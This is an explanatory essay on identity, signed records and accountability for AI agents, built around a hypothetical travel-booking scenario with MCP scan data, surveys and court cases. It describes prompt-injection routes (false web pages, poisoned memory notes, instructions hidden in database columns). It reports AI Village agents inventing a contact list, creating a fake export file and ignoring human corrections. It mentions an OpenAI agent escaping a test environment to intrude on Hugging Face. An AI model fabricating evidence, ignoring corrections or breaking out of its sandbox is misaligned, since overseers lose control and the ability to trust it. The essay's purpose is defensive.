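Some tokens record a purpose as well as an action. AGENTCAP's tokens include the intent that the model declared, but the model is the party in doubt. A hijacked Haven would declare that it was paying a bill, and that would be true, because Haven has been misled about the account and not about the task. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore use the declaration to prevent a token issued for one purpose from being used for another, not as evidence of good behaviour.

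A declaration can still expose a contradiction. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, have the agent fill in a form about each call, covering its purpose, effect, risk and sources, and compare the answers with facts that the server holds. For an amount, the rule is

$$b_{\text{call}} \le b_{\text{declared}} \le b_{\text{user}}$$

so the agent may neither spend more than it declared nor declare more than the user's limit. A serious contradiction leads to refusal and uncertainty leads to human review, while a matching answer adds no authority. The system blocked all 96 serious contradictions in a set of 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, which mainly shows that the software follows its rules. In Haven's case, the form and the call would name the same account. A server with no record of the hotel's real account could at best pass the request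 to a person.

Intent that the user signs is much better evidence, because an attacker who controls only Haven can't forge it. But its wording may not match what the user wants. If the user signs "a hotel near the Louvre, five nights, under $900", a check can establish that a booking fits this description, but not that the user would be happy with it. An attacker can then steer Haven to any unwanted booking that fits, such as a dreadful hotel at $899, while the check refuses a wonderful one at $905. A more detailed description allows fewer bookings, but it may also exclude hotels the user would have liked. Signing for one exact booking leaves an attacker very little room, provided that the user reads it carefully, but the user then has to review every purchase.

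AP2 supports both ends of this range. A user who is present approves the finished purchase, while a user who is away signs limits beforehand, and the agent uses its own key to sign purchases within them (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026). Aviv and colleagues require services to enforce those limits, but explicitly don't assume that the limits express what the user wanted. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for users who are present leaves the list of limits empty, and that the software treats an empty list as no violation.

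Their defence, A-VIP, compares the cart with the listing that the agent saw and prevents the agent from choosing the payment account. It blocked attacks that altered the cart or fetched another user's payment details, which had succeeded in 56% and 90% of trials respectively, and it raised no false alarms. It couldn't block the attack that used a factual claim, because the resulting cart matched the listing. For such cases, A-VIP asks the user to confirm spending that the signed intent doesn't cover, and a stated budget removes the need to ask. AP2's records can show what information each participant received, as Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes, but the user has already paid by the time anyone examines them in a dispute.

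### Proofs that an action satisfies a policy

If the user's wishes can be written as a formal rule, an agent can attach a proof that its action obeys the rule. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* translates such rules into arithmetic in which zero means "true" and any positive number means "false". An equation becomes a squared difference, "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose Haven may pay hotel account $h_1$ or $h_2$, up to $600. For payee $p$ and amount $x$, the rule becomes

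$$f(p, x) = (p - h_1)^2 (p - h_2)^2 + R(x)$$

where $R(x)$ is 0 if the amount is within the limit and 1 otherwise. If the accounts are numbers 17 and 42, a $600 payment to account 17 gives 0. The same payment to account 20 gives $3^2 \times 22^2 = 4{,}356$, so no honest proof of compliance exists for it.

The agent sends a short cryptographic proof that $f = 0$, along with the action and an identifier for the policy. The bank checks the proof without trusting the agent. The proof can also hide private inputs, so an airline could confirm that a price is within the traveller's budget without learning that the budget is $5,000. A bank that already has the list of accounts and the limit gains little from the proof, since it can compare the numbers itself.

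A certificate proves that an action is in $S$. As the paper states, it doesn't prove that the policy is wise or that the translation into arithmetic is free of bugs. If the attacker's account had got onto the list, the proof for Haven's payment would still be valid. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) has the same limit. It makes the agent express each action in a strict format, and a solver checks whether the action is consistent with a set of safety rules.

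*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that a correctly enforced policy can still exclude safe calls or leave gaps. It proposes a stronger check, in which the agent must prove that the particular call keeps a commitment about outcomes before the call can run. For the deposit, a suitable commitment would be that the money reaches the hotel the user chose. To prove that, Haven would need a reliable premise about which account belongs to the hotel, and the attacker had falsified that information.

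## What is lost when a credential is missing or a component is left out

When Haven paid the wrong account, the bank had a complete record of the request. Investigators often have much less information. Suppose the user wanted to fly to Paris on 12 May but finds that Skyway has bought two non-refundable seats for 19 May at $1,400.

The cause was a note that Haven wrote in a memory store, a database where all the agents on the trip keep notes. Haven saw that hotel rooms were cheaper from 19 May and wrote "travel date: 19 May". Skyway read the note and asked a tool server for seats on that date, and the tool server sent the order to the booking service. The user's permission to buy specified two passengers and a price of $1,400 but no date, so no check stopped the purchase. The credentials that the agents and the tool server used determine how much of this an investigator can establish.

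### One wrong booking, four sets of records

| Arrangement | Who acted | By whose authority | On what input | With what result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyway used the user's login | The user, any agent with the login, or a thief | The account's, with no trace of what the user delegated | Unknown | Two seats for 19 May |
| Several agents shared an API key | Any agent or person with the key | The key owner's, with no trace of the user's grant | Unknown | Two seats for 19 May |
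| Each agent had a key, but the tool server had none | Skyway's key signed a call to the tool server, but the next step is uncertain | The user's, through Atlas, as far as the tool server | Skyway's arguments, but not the tool server's replies | Two seats for 19 May, perhaps not what Skyway asked for |
| Every component had a key and signed its part | Skyway's key, then the tool server's | The user's, through Atlas | Haven's note, among other things | Two seats for 19 May, as Skyway asked |

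The last column changes little because the booking service always keeps its own record of what it sold.

If an agent logs in as the user, the airline can't tell whether an agent was involved. The user may have clicked on the wrong date and then blamed Skyway. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes sharing one's own credentials with an agent as a common pattern that leaves gaps in accountability. The gaps are worst in payments and health records, which need non-repudiation, meaning a party can't credibly deny an action later.

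A shared API key probably rules out the user, who doesn't have it, but doesn't help distinguish among Atlas, Skyway, Haven and the operator's staff. In *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale*, Deville gives the rough example of a company of 100 people who each use three AI assistants, with ten instances of each a day, for a total of 3,000 agent instances daily. If an employee's agents all use that employee's account, a service such as GitHub can identify them only as "alice@company.com". In Deville's article, Andor Kesselman, who co-chairs the Decentralized Identity Foundation's working group on AI agents, compares this to lending a car key that then passes through several hands, so that after a crash the owner can't prove who was driving.

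In the third arrangement, the investigator has one good piece of evidence, Skyway's signed call to the tool server. If the tool server can produce a signed call for 19 May, Skyway's key signed a request for that date, because the tool server couldn't have forged the signature. But a signed call for 12 May from Skyway's operator proves little, because the operator could have signed it after the complaint. The tool server may have listed the 19 May flight under 12 May in its search results, but without a signature on those results, nobody can prove what it sent.

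When every component signs, the investigator can follow the order back to Skyway's request, find the note among the data Skyway read, and see that Haven's key signed the note. The investigator still can't be sure whether the note made the model choose 19 May, because the model also read plenty of other text. Running Skyway again with and without the note would help answer that, if its model gives reasonably consistent answers.

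Even then, some questions about cause have no single answer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three reasons why it may be impossible to find the agent that caused an outcome. The record may have gaps, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record, or there may be no decisive step. Better records help with the first two. But if Atlas passed on the task without a date, Haven wrote a careless note and Skyway trusted it, all three together caused the harm, and signatures can't identify one agent as the cause.

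### Components without an identity

Operators tend to leave out other components besides the tool server. Each omission leaves a different question open, which can sometimes be answered from ordinary records.

| Component without its own identity | Question that goes unanswered | Other evidence that could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | Did Skyway choose the flight, or did a helper? | The operator's process logs and saved messages between the two |
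| Tool server | Did it pass on the request and the reply unchanged? | The booking service's log, compared with Skyway's |
| Memory store | Who wrote the note, and when? | The database's change history and backups |
| Retrieved document | What did the page contain when the agent read it? | A saved copy, a web archive or the site's version history |
| Model endpoint | Which model produced the decision? | The provider's usage and billing records, or a replay |
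| Gateway | Did the request pass through the check, and under which policy? | The booking service's record of where the request came from, and the history of policy changes |
| Log writer | Is the record complete and unaltered? | Copies that other parties hold, such as the airline's order and the bank statement |

The log writer matters most because the evidence for every other row usually passes through a log. If Skyway writes its own log, a hijacked Skyway can leave out incriminating entries. A separate log writer with its own key prevents Skyway from forging entries in the log writer's name, but the log writer can record only what reaches it. A copy held by someone with different interests is therefore often more useful than a second signature from the same operator. The airline has no motive to help Skyway's operator hide a mistake, although it does have a motive to deny its own.

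A missing identity for the model endpoint (the address where Skyway sends text and gets the model's answer) does less harm to this investigation. The airline can refund the ticket without knowing which model chose the date. The gap is serious if the operator wants to know whether other travellers are at risk, because a fault in one model could affect every agent that uses it.

### Unsigned inputs to signed actions

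Skyway's signature covers the order for 19 May but not the note that led to it. Anyone who can write to the memory store can therefore influence the order, much as the false web page influenced Haven's payment. The signature remains valid and may mislead an investigator, because a signed order looks deliberate.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, to look the list up. Sonnet didn't find one and created an empty file whose name made it look like an export of the list. Every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours, before a human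 stopped them.

A record of who created the file, and on what evidence, would have made the mistake easy for an investigator to trace. But it might not have stopped the agents, who kept searching even though people repeatedly told them the list didn't exist. A signature from Sonnet would have shown that Sonnet made the file, but an agent that ignores a direct correction may well ignore a signature too.

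Human approval doesn't remove the problem. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, study networks in which companies exchange data under machine-readable policies. In their design, an agent examines a company's database and drafts a policy, which can take effect only with a record of human approval that the agent can't create itself. But a column name or sample value in the database can contain an attacker's instruction to the agent, which may then draft a policy that serves the attacker and submit it to an honest reviewer.

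Lee and Lee also tested 90 prepared edits to a data-sharing agreement and found that 75 changed what it allowed or required. Six of the 90 changed only how the system classified a data field. All six altered the agreement's effect without changing its text, and a program that checked for text changes missed them all. A signature over the text alone would also have remained valid. Signing helps only if it covers everything that determines the text's meaning, including definitions stored elsewhere.

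Skyway's operator could put a hash of each input in the signed request. An investigator who finds Haven's note could then confirm that Skyway had read exactly that version. The operator would also have to keep the inputs, because a hash is useless if the original note is lost. The inputs may contain passport numbers and private emails, so a full record is easier to justify for purchases than for fare searches.

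### Losing prevention and losing evidence

A missing credential can leave no way to stop an act or, separately, no way to show who did it.

In an example from Reid and colleagues, only prevention fails. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in its access system. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. An investigator with the logs could establish which agent made the deal, what its limit was at each moment, and when the company changed it. The company still has to seek a refund through the marketplace's dispute process.

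A well-restricted shared key can block a harmful action without identifying the agent that attempted it. Suppose twenty agents share an API key that permits only fare searches. An attacker hijacks one of them and makes it try to buy a ticket. The booking service refuses, so nobody loses any money, but its log shows only that somebody with the key tried. The operator can't tell which agent to shut down. As Deville points out, revoking a shared token stops every agent that relies on it, so the operator has to stop all twenty or leave the hijacked one running.

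*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a company's customer database was exposed through an MCP server that was meant for internal use but required no credential. Anyone who could connect could search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. Because no request needed a credential, the server also had none to log.

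Operators can sometimes undo an action they failed to prevent. Reid and colleagues suggest clearance periods, during which either side can cancel a deal before it becomes final. A one-day period would have let both the hardware buyer and the user with the wrong flight cancel. Lost evidence is harder to replace, because giving the twenty agents separate keys now won't show which of them acted last Tuesday.

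### How many MCP servers ask for a credential

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that the security company Knostic found 1,862 MCP servers on the internet and checked 119 of them by hand. All 119 showed their list of tools to anyone who asked, which doesn't prove that they would also have run those tools for anyone. Prakash cites the scan as covering about 2,000 servers, all without authentication, which is a broader claim than Goldberg's.

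Later scans are larger, but they measure different things. SiliconANGLE reported in December 2025 that the security company Bitsight had found roughly 1,000 exposed servers with no authorization. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted every service that answered its scanner and read the tool lists without running any tools. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) also tested how servers behaved.

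| Scan | Date | Servers examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | 2025 | 119 of 1,862 found | All listed their tools without authentication |
| Bitsight, via SiliconANGLE | December 2025 | Not comparable | About 1,000 servers had no authorization |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | 12,520 | 11,379 listed at least one tool |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication, 29.00% used a static token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth |
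| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 | 91.8% had no OAuth |

The best estimate of the share of servers with no authentication is 40.55%, from Zhou and colleagues, because they sorted a large sample by the kind of credential required. Knostic found no authentication on any of its 119 servers, which would have been practically impossible if they were a random sample of the same population. Its sample was probably unrepresentative, or servers improved in the meantime.

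Padilla's much higher figure of 91.8% counts servers without OAuth, which may still require an API key. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, the sum of the servers with no authentication and those with static secrets. The remaining difference may come from Padilla's sample, which may include more hobby projects because it drew on code repositories and package directories as well as internet scans. The two figures are therefore poor evidence that authentication got worse between May and July.

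An API key is better than no credential, but it does little for attribution. NIST warns that such keys "do not prove identity". OAuth doesn't guarantee a sound check either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it (coincidentally the same number as in Knostic's sample) and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The researchers tested only servers that let new client programs register automatically and that they could test from start to finish. These were about 5% of the OAuth servers they had found, so the result may not hold for the rest.

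All these figures are counts of servers, not requests. Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. The scans don't include servers inside company networks. But some exposed servers would matter to a traveller, since Censys counted 61 services for travel and booking and 642 for agent memory.

### Surveys of shared and borrowed credentials

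Most surveys on this subject come from companies that sell a solution. One example is the 45.6% figure for shared API keys that Otsuka and colleagues repeat. Claw Times traces it to a survey of 919 people by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The identity vendor Aembit sponsored the survey. Among the organisations surveyed, 43% used shared service accounts, 31% let agents act under a human user's identity, and only 36% gave an agent its own identity. Respondents could name more than one arrangement.

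The Cloud Security Alliance press release *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) gives the share as 68%. That figure covers all survey respondents except the 32% who said they could make the distinction "very clearly", so it may include organisations that can do it fairly well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whatever started them, though only 25% agreed strongly.

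People's confidence in their own records varies with the question, and tracing an action to one's own satisfaction is easier than proving it to an auditor. In another vendor-funded survey, from February 2026, 84% doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). Employees also hand over credentials that their employers may not know about. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, again from an identity vendor, reports that 16% of workers share logins and passwords with AI tools, which include chatbots as well as agents.

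*Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*, a newer report from the news site VentureBeat, found that 69% of companies let at least some of their agents share credentials. Aona, a security vendor, dates the survey to 16 July 2026 and puts the sample at 107 enterprises. A later round, VentureBeat's *Agentic security*, found sharing in nearly two-thirds of agent fleets, too small a drop to count as progress.

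In the July survey, 47 of the 74 companies that allowed credential sharing (63.5%) had experienced a security incident or near miss, compared with nine of the 22 where every agent had its own identity (40.9%). The difference is 22.6 percentage points, but the sample is small and the 95% confidence interval, about −1 to 46 points, barely includes zero, so chance could explain it. Companies that share credentials may also run more agents or be careless in other ways. The result is consistent with sharing being dangerous, but it is weak evidence that separate identities would have prevented the incidents.

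NIST gives no percentages. It draws on public comments and conversations with people who build and use agents to explain why sharing continues. An API key is often the quickest way to get a trial agent working, and many developers run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. NIST concludes that, for consumers, the secure option also has to be the easy one.

### When ordinary logs are enough

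Operators can often work out what happened from account records, network addresses and timestamps, without a key for each agent. If one company runs every agent and keeps good logs, it can usually look up which copy of Skyway served this traveller. Reid and colleagues consider it tractable in that setting to find both the responsible agent and its principal. Many disputes also don't depend on which agent acted. For example, an airline that refunds any booking cancelled within a day doesn't need to know who made it.

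Timestamps can identify one agent among several that share a key, provided that there isn't much traffic. Suppose the other agents together send $\lambda$ requests per second, and the clocks are accurate enough to place the order within a window of $w$ seconds. If requests arrive independently, the chance that no other agent sent one in that window is

$$P(\text{no other candidate}) = e^{-\lambda w}$$

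If ten copies of Skyway each send one request every ten minutes, $\lambda$ for the other nine is 0.015 requests per second. A two-second window then gives a 97% chance that only one copy fits the recorded time. If a thousand copies each send a request every minute, about 33 other requests would fall in the same window. The details of the order would narrow these down, since few of them would be for two seats to Paris on 19 May.

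Network addresses help less than they used to. Of the 8,758 addresses in Censys' scan, 21.4% hosted at least two MCP services, and one hosted 177. An address in the booking service's log may therefore lead only to a relay with dozens of servers behind it. Logs may also be gone by the time somebody needs them. In the three days between two of Padilla's scans, 41.6% of the confirmed servers disappeared. Some may only have moved, but an investigator who arrives a month later can't count on finding the server or its records.

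Ordinary logs are weakest when the parties disagree. If Skyway's operator and the booking service each produce a log that shows the other at fault, neither log is signed by the other side, and each owner could have edited its own. Even accurate logs may be hard to combine, because one party files the purchase under a task number and the other under an order number. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identifiers and a log in which each organisation signs the entries for its own agents. They note that a signed entry doesn't prove the action took place, but it commits the organisation to its account. This may be more trouble than it is worth for a $1,400 ticket, but it seems well worth the effort for companies whose agents trade with one another every day.

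### Agents that no issuer covers

Shared identifiers require an agreement, which often doesn't exist on the open internet. Commercial platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues add that a platform has no incentive to vouch for agents it doesn't control. They compare this with website encryption, where Let's Encrypt, a free and automated certificate authority, made certificates nearly universal. Nobody has built or funded an equivalent for agents.

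As with did:key, an agent that a hotel blocks for not paying can return under a new identifier. Limiting each newcomer to one room would reduce the hotel's loss each time, but the limit would also apply to honest newcomers.

Counting agents is also an unreliable way to count people. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Having many agents isn't dishonest in itself, but a service that treats 88 agents' recommendations as independent opinions could be relying on one person.

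Reid and colleagues propose giving each person at most one root credential and tying all of that person's agents to it. A hotel could then block the person, and a reputation system could count the 88 recommendations as one. But enforcing this limit usually relies on checking identity documents, phone numbers or bank cards, and Reid and colleagues concede that these checks are hard to scale. The checks would also make it easier to track a person across services.

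Until a credential scheme covers most agents, a missing credential is only weak evidence that an agent is dishonest. Suppose 95% of dishonest agents and 60% of honest ones arrive without a credential (both figures are invented). A missing credential then multiplies the odds of dishonesty by only $0.95 / 0.60 \approx 1.6$. If only 2% of honest agents arrived without one, it would multiply the odds by 47.5. In the first case, a hotel has little reason to conclude that an agent without a credential is dishonest, but it may still refuse to hold twenty rooms for an agent it can't identify, because it would have nobody to pursue for the money.

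## From a signed record to a responsible party

Suppose every component on the Paris trip had its own key when Skyway bought the seats for 19 May. An investigator can then show which component's key signed each message. To get the $1,400 back, the user also needs unaltered records and a person or company that has to pay.

### Receipts and chained logs

Skyway's signature on the order protects the booking service, because Skyway's operator can't easily deny that its key made the order. A signed receipt protects the other side. After selling the seats, the booking service signs and returns a short record containing the result, the time and a hash of the order. It can't claim that no order arrived, or that it sold seats for 12 May. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) wants the receipt to go to the person the agent acts for, who can then challenge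 the act. Skyway had no reason to question a receipt for 19 May, but the user would have noticed the date, perhaps early enough to cancel.

A receipt covers one transaction. To preserve a whole sequence of events, a log writer can chain its entries together. Starting from a fixed value $h_0$, it computes for each record $r_i$

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

and stores $h_i$ next to the record. Three entries from the trip would look like this:

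| Entry | Record | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02, Skyway searches for flights | $h_1 = H(h_0 \parallel r_1)$ |
| 2 | 10:05, Haven writes "travel date: 19 May" | $h_2 = H(h_1 \parallel r_2)$ |
| 3 | 10:06, Skyway orders two seats for 19 May | $h_3 = H(h_2 \parallel r_3)$ |

Suppose Haven's operator keeps this log for all the agents, and an employee deletes entry 2 to hide Haven's mistake. An investigator who recomputes the chain gets $H(h_1 \parallel r_3)$ for the last entry, which doesn't match the stored $h_3$. Changing a word in entry 2 would also cause a mismatch.

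But the employee can recompute the chain too, because a hash function needs no secret. If the employee replaces $h_3$ with $H(h_1 \parallel r_3)$, the two remaining entries form a valid chain. The log writer should therefore also sign the hashes, so that an employee without the signing key can't sign the replacement. However, if Haven's operator has both the signing key and the only copy of the log, it can rewrite and re-sign everything, and the investigator will find nothing wrong.

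The remedy is to give someone else the latest hash, a 32-byte value that commits the operator to every entry before it. If Skyway had sent $h_3$ with its order and the booking service had copied it into the receipt, the rewritten log would not contain the hash on the receipt.

An outside copy also helps detect entries deleted from the end of the log. Deleting entry 3 leaves a valid log of two entries, and only someone who knows about the third can tell that it is missing. A copy doesn't help if Haven's note never reached the log writer, because the chain would then run unbroken from the search to the order.

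### Proving an act and answering for it

Signed receipts and logs support non-repudiation, but only of the fact that a particular key signed something. A party can admit that and still refuse to pay. Skyway's operator might argue that a thief had the key, that the user should have fixed the date in the grant, or that Haven's operator is to blame for the note. The user's own approval is also supposed to provide non-repudiation, but NIST warns that agents undermine this when they ask so often that people learn to click "allow" without thinking.

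Who is responsible for an act is a legal question, and courts can disagree about it even when they know how the software works. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser with an assistant that shops on Amazon for its users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant depends on both the user's directions and instructions from Perplexity's servers. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. In March 2026, a district court found that Perplexity had probably broken the law because Amazon hadn't authorised its access, regardless of what its users had permitted. In August, an appeals court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers (Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under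 CFAA* (2026) describes both rulings.

A signed log of every click would probably not have settled this, because the courts disagreed about the meaning of "access" in the law. The appeals ruling concerns only a preliminary injunction under that law and its Californian counterpart, and it doesn't decide who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

The intrusion into Hugging Face shows that finding the party behind an agent may not be enough to establish responsibility either. The agent was OpenAI's and had broken out of a test environment. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports a general view that OpenAI probably didn't violate the hacking law, partly because the law requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. Other laws may still require a company to pay for damage its agent causes.

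### Recording who authorised an act

Two protocols from 2026 try to give investigators better evidence of a person's authorisation. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes the Human Delegation Provenance protocol. An HDP token contains the authorising person, the scope of the task and a session number, and its issuer signs all of these. Each agent then adds a "hop", a record with its identifier, the time and a summary of what it intends to do. The signature on hop $n$ covers the issuer's original signature $\sigma_0$ and every earlier hop:

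$$\sigma_n = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, [\sigma_0, \mathit{hop}_1, \sigma_1, \ldots, \mathit{hop}_{n-1}, \sigma_{n-1}, \mathit{hop}_n])$$

A service can verify all of this offline with the issuer's public key, the session number and the current time. Unlike a capability token, an HDP token only records what the person authorised, and other software has to enforce it.

In version 0.1, $sk$ is the issuer's key for every hop. Dalugoda acknowledges that a hop signature shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that a particular agent produced it. It could not prove that Skyway, rather than Atlas, chose the flight. The agents also need either a copy of the issuer's key or a service that signs for them, and a hijacked agent with a copy could forge the whole chain. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in version 0.2. Even then, someone could remove the last hop without breaking the chain, as with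 the last entry in a log.

The evidence about the person is also indirect. If the issuer is the company that runs the agents, its signature proves only that the company says the user authorised the task. Dalugoda does not claim that the tokens have any special legal status, only that they leave an evidence trail for audits. The software is public, but the paper reports no experiments. Dalugoda estimates that checking ten hops takes under 2 milliseconds and that a ten-hop token is 4 to 8 kilobytes long.

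In *Mandato* (2026), Racioppi has the principal sign the authorisation personally. A mandate has the form

$$M = (\mathit{id}, P, A, \Sigma, \Gamma, V, D, \sigma_P)$$

where $P$ is the principal, $A$ the agent's key and software version, $\Sigma$ the permitted tools and arguments, $\Gamma$ conditions such as the time of day, $V$ the period of validity and $D$ the rules for delegation. The principal's signature $\sigma_P$ covers all the other fields. A proxy between the agents and their MCP servers compares each call with the mandate, then allows it, refuses it or asks a person. It records every decision in a hash-chained log.

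The operator periodically obtains a timestamp for the log from an outside provider. If it does this once an hour, on the hour, it has 54 minutes to rewrite the entry for Skyway's order at 10:06. Racioppi accepts this limit and suggests shorter intervals or a second signer. His claim that an auditor can verify that the log is complete without trusting the operator seems too strong. The log is complete only if the servers refused every connection that didn't come from the proxy, and the log can't show how the servers were configured.

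Mandato's legal claims go further than HDP's. Racioppi models the mandate on the Italian mandato contract, under which one person acts in another's name, and argues that signing a mandate is a legal act. But he calls this reading "not settled doctrine" and leaves it to scholars and courts. A more established benefit is that EU law presumes that data with a "qualified" timestamp is intact, so anyone who alleges tampering has to show it, though the entries may still be false.

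Mandato has not been measured yet, but Racioppi has published targets. The proxy should add no more than 5% of a tool's median running time for 95% of automatic decisions, and the log should contain every call even if the proxy restarts. Meeting both targets would not have helped the traveller, because without a date in the mandate, the proxy would still have allowed and logged the 19 May booking.

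### Binding an agent to a person or company

An agent isn't a legal entity, so a claim for $1,400 needs a defendant other than the agent, Skyway. Chan and colleagues define identity binding as authenticating the identity of a legal entity, such as a person or a company, and then linking that identity to an agent, an agent instance or its actions. With did:key, the first step might be to check Skyway Travel Ltd's registration papers, and the second might be a signed statement that the company operates the agent with this key.

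The party bound to an agent is not necessarily fully responsible for its actions. If an employee uses an agent at work, a manager who reviewed its actions and the company itself may share the blame. Binding gives an investigator a starting point. The party's name need not be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for legal action, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. A service might learn only that some real person is responsible.

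### Whether the agent needs an identity of its own

Even if only a person or company can pay, an agent may still need its own identity. A NIST paper starts from the premise that accountability requires checking the identity and permissions of whoever attempts a transaction, which a borrowed login prevents. It concludes that agents need unique identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates them.

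Bucci and colleagues consider an identity most useful for finding a responsible party. They argue that an agent can never be one, because it may exist for only seconds and nobody can usefully punish it. They compare an agent's identifier to the vehicle identification number (VIN) of a car that runs into yours at a traffic light. The VIN identifies the car, but you want to know who was driving. They also doubt that agents can keep a private key secret, and point out that a malicious person can always start another agent that behaves the same way.

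The objection about secrets is the weakest of these, since a separate signer can keep the key out of the model's reach. The point about responsibility is correct, but it doesn't rule out NIST's proposal, which ties each agent to somebody who can be responsible. A car's VIN is useful as well, for example when a manufacturer has to recall cars with faulty brakes. Whether an agent needs an identifier depends on the task:

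| Task | Identifier for the agent | Link to a person or company |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one hijacked copy of Skyway | Needed | Not needed |
| Find other trips with the same fault | Needed, with the software version | Not needed |
| Claim a refund | Useful if several companies' agents took part | Needed |
| Keep out a repeat offender | Not enough, because a new identifier is cheap | Needed |

Bucci and colleagues concede that an identifier might help stop an agent from continuing to do harm. Chan and colleagues add that an identifier could connect sub-agents to the agent that created them, or reveal that a single agent had harmed people on several platforms.

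For refunds, Bucci and colleagues propose passing responsibility along the delegation chain. The user would complain to Atlas's operator, which would complain to Skyway's, and nobody would need a globally recognised identity. This works if each party knows the next one and can make it pay. It is too slow to stop an agent that is still buying tickets, and it doesn't settle who should finally bear the loss. Bucci and colleagues think it seems unfair to blame a person who wrote an innocent prompt, as the user did here with "fly to Paris on 12 May".

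An agent's identifier also lets a service block the agent, so some operators have a reason to avoid using one. Ropes & Gray note that Perplexity declined to label its assistant's requests in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block them. The dispute over whether agents must identify themselves is therefore partly about access, and operators that expect services to block their agents are unlikely to identify them voluntarily.

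### What attribution reveals about the user

A link that lets an investigator trace an agent to its user can also let an advertiser or an employer do so. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, raised this concern after IETF 127, a November meeting of the body that sets many internet standards. Web tracking already shows which airline sites somebody visited. An agent's instructions may also reveal that the traveller has a medical condition, can't spend more than a certain amount, and needs to reach a job interview without their current employer knowing. No service needs all of that information, but services that receive the same identifier could combine their data.

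One defence is a separate identifier for each relationship. Skyway's operator could keep a secret key $k$ for each user and compute

$$u_s = \mathrm{HMAC}(k, s)$$

for each service $s$. The booking service would always see the same value for this user, so it could recognise or block the account. A hotel site would see a different value, and the two couldn't match them. The secret is essential. If the identifier were a plain hash of the user's email address, anyone with a list of addresses could hash each one and look for a match.

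Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that websites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one account behind a shared agent. This spares the agent's other users when one user misbehaves. The ID protects users from being tracked across sites only if each site receives a different value for the same user.

Selective disclosure lets the holder of a credential reveal only some of the facts in it. In a common design, the issuer mixes each fact with a random value, hashes the result, and signs the list of hashes. The holder gives a service the chosen facts and their random values, which the service can check against the signed list. Skyway could show that a registered company operates it without showing the company's name. HDP tokens don't offer this, because removing the person's details invalidates the issuer's signature.

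Hiding the facts doesn't always prevent linking. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, credentials in the formats planned for the EU's digital identity wallet carry the same issuer signature every time the holder shows them. An issuer that colludes with a service could recognise its own signature and connect the visit to the user. EU law prohibits such tracking without the user's permission, but the format doesn't prevent it. Neither technique hides who is flying if Skyway has to enter a passport number to buy a ticket.

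### China's split between two agencies

China's national identity layer for agents uses separate identifiers and selective disclosure, but keeps a way to identify the person behind an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* described the system in July 2026, before a launch planned for the third quarter, and contains no operating data. Some of the paper's writers built and run the system, and the lead author has a commercial stake in it.

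A user first proves their identity to the Ministry of Public Security with a face check. The ministry then sends a reference number for that person, without their name, to the State Information Center (SIC), another government body. The SIC links the number to the public key of each agent the user registers and issues the agent a credential.

| Party | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
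| Ministry of Public Security | Which person has which reference number | Which agents the person uses |
| SIC | Which agents belong to which reference number | The person's name |
| A service the agent calls | The agent's identifier, and that a verified person or organisation is behind it | The name and the reference number |

To trace an agent to the person responsible, a legal authority first makes the SIC reveal the reference number, then makes the ministry reveal the name. Only the authority sees the whole link. A thief who breaks into one agency's database gets only half of the link, and businesses can't leak or sell the name because they don't have it. But a defrauded customer can't find the responsible person without going through the authorities.

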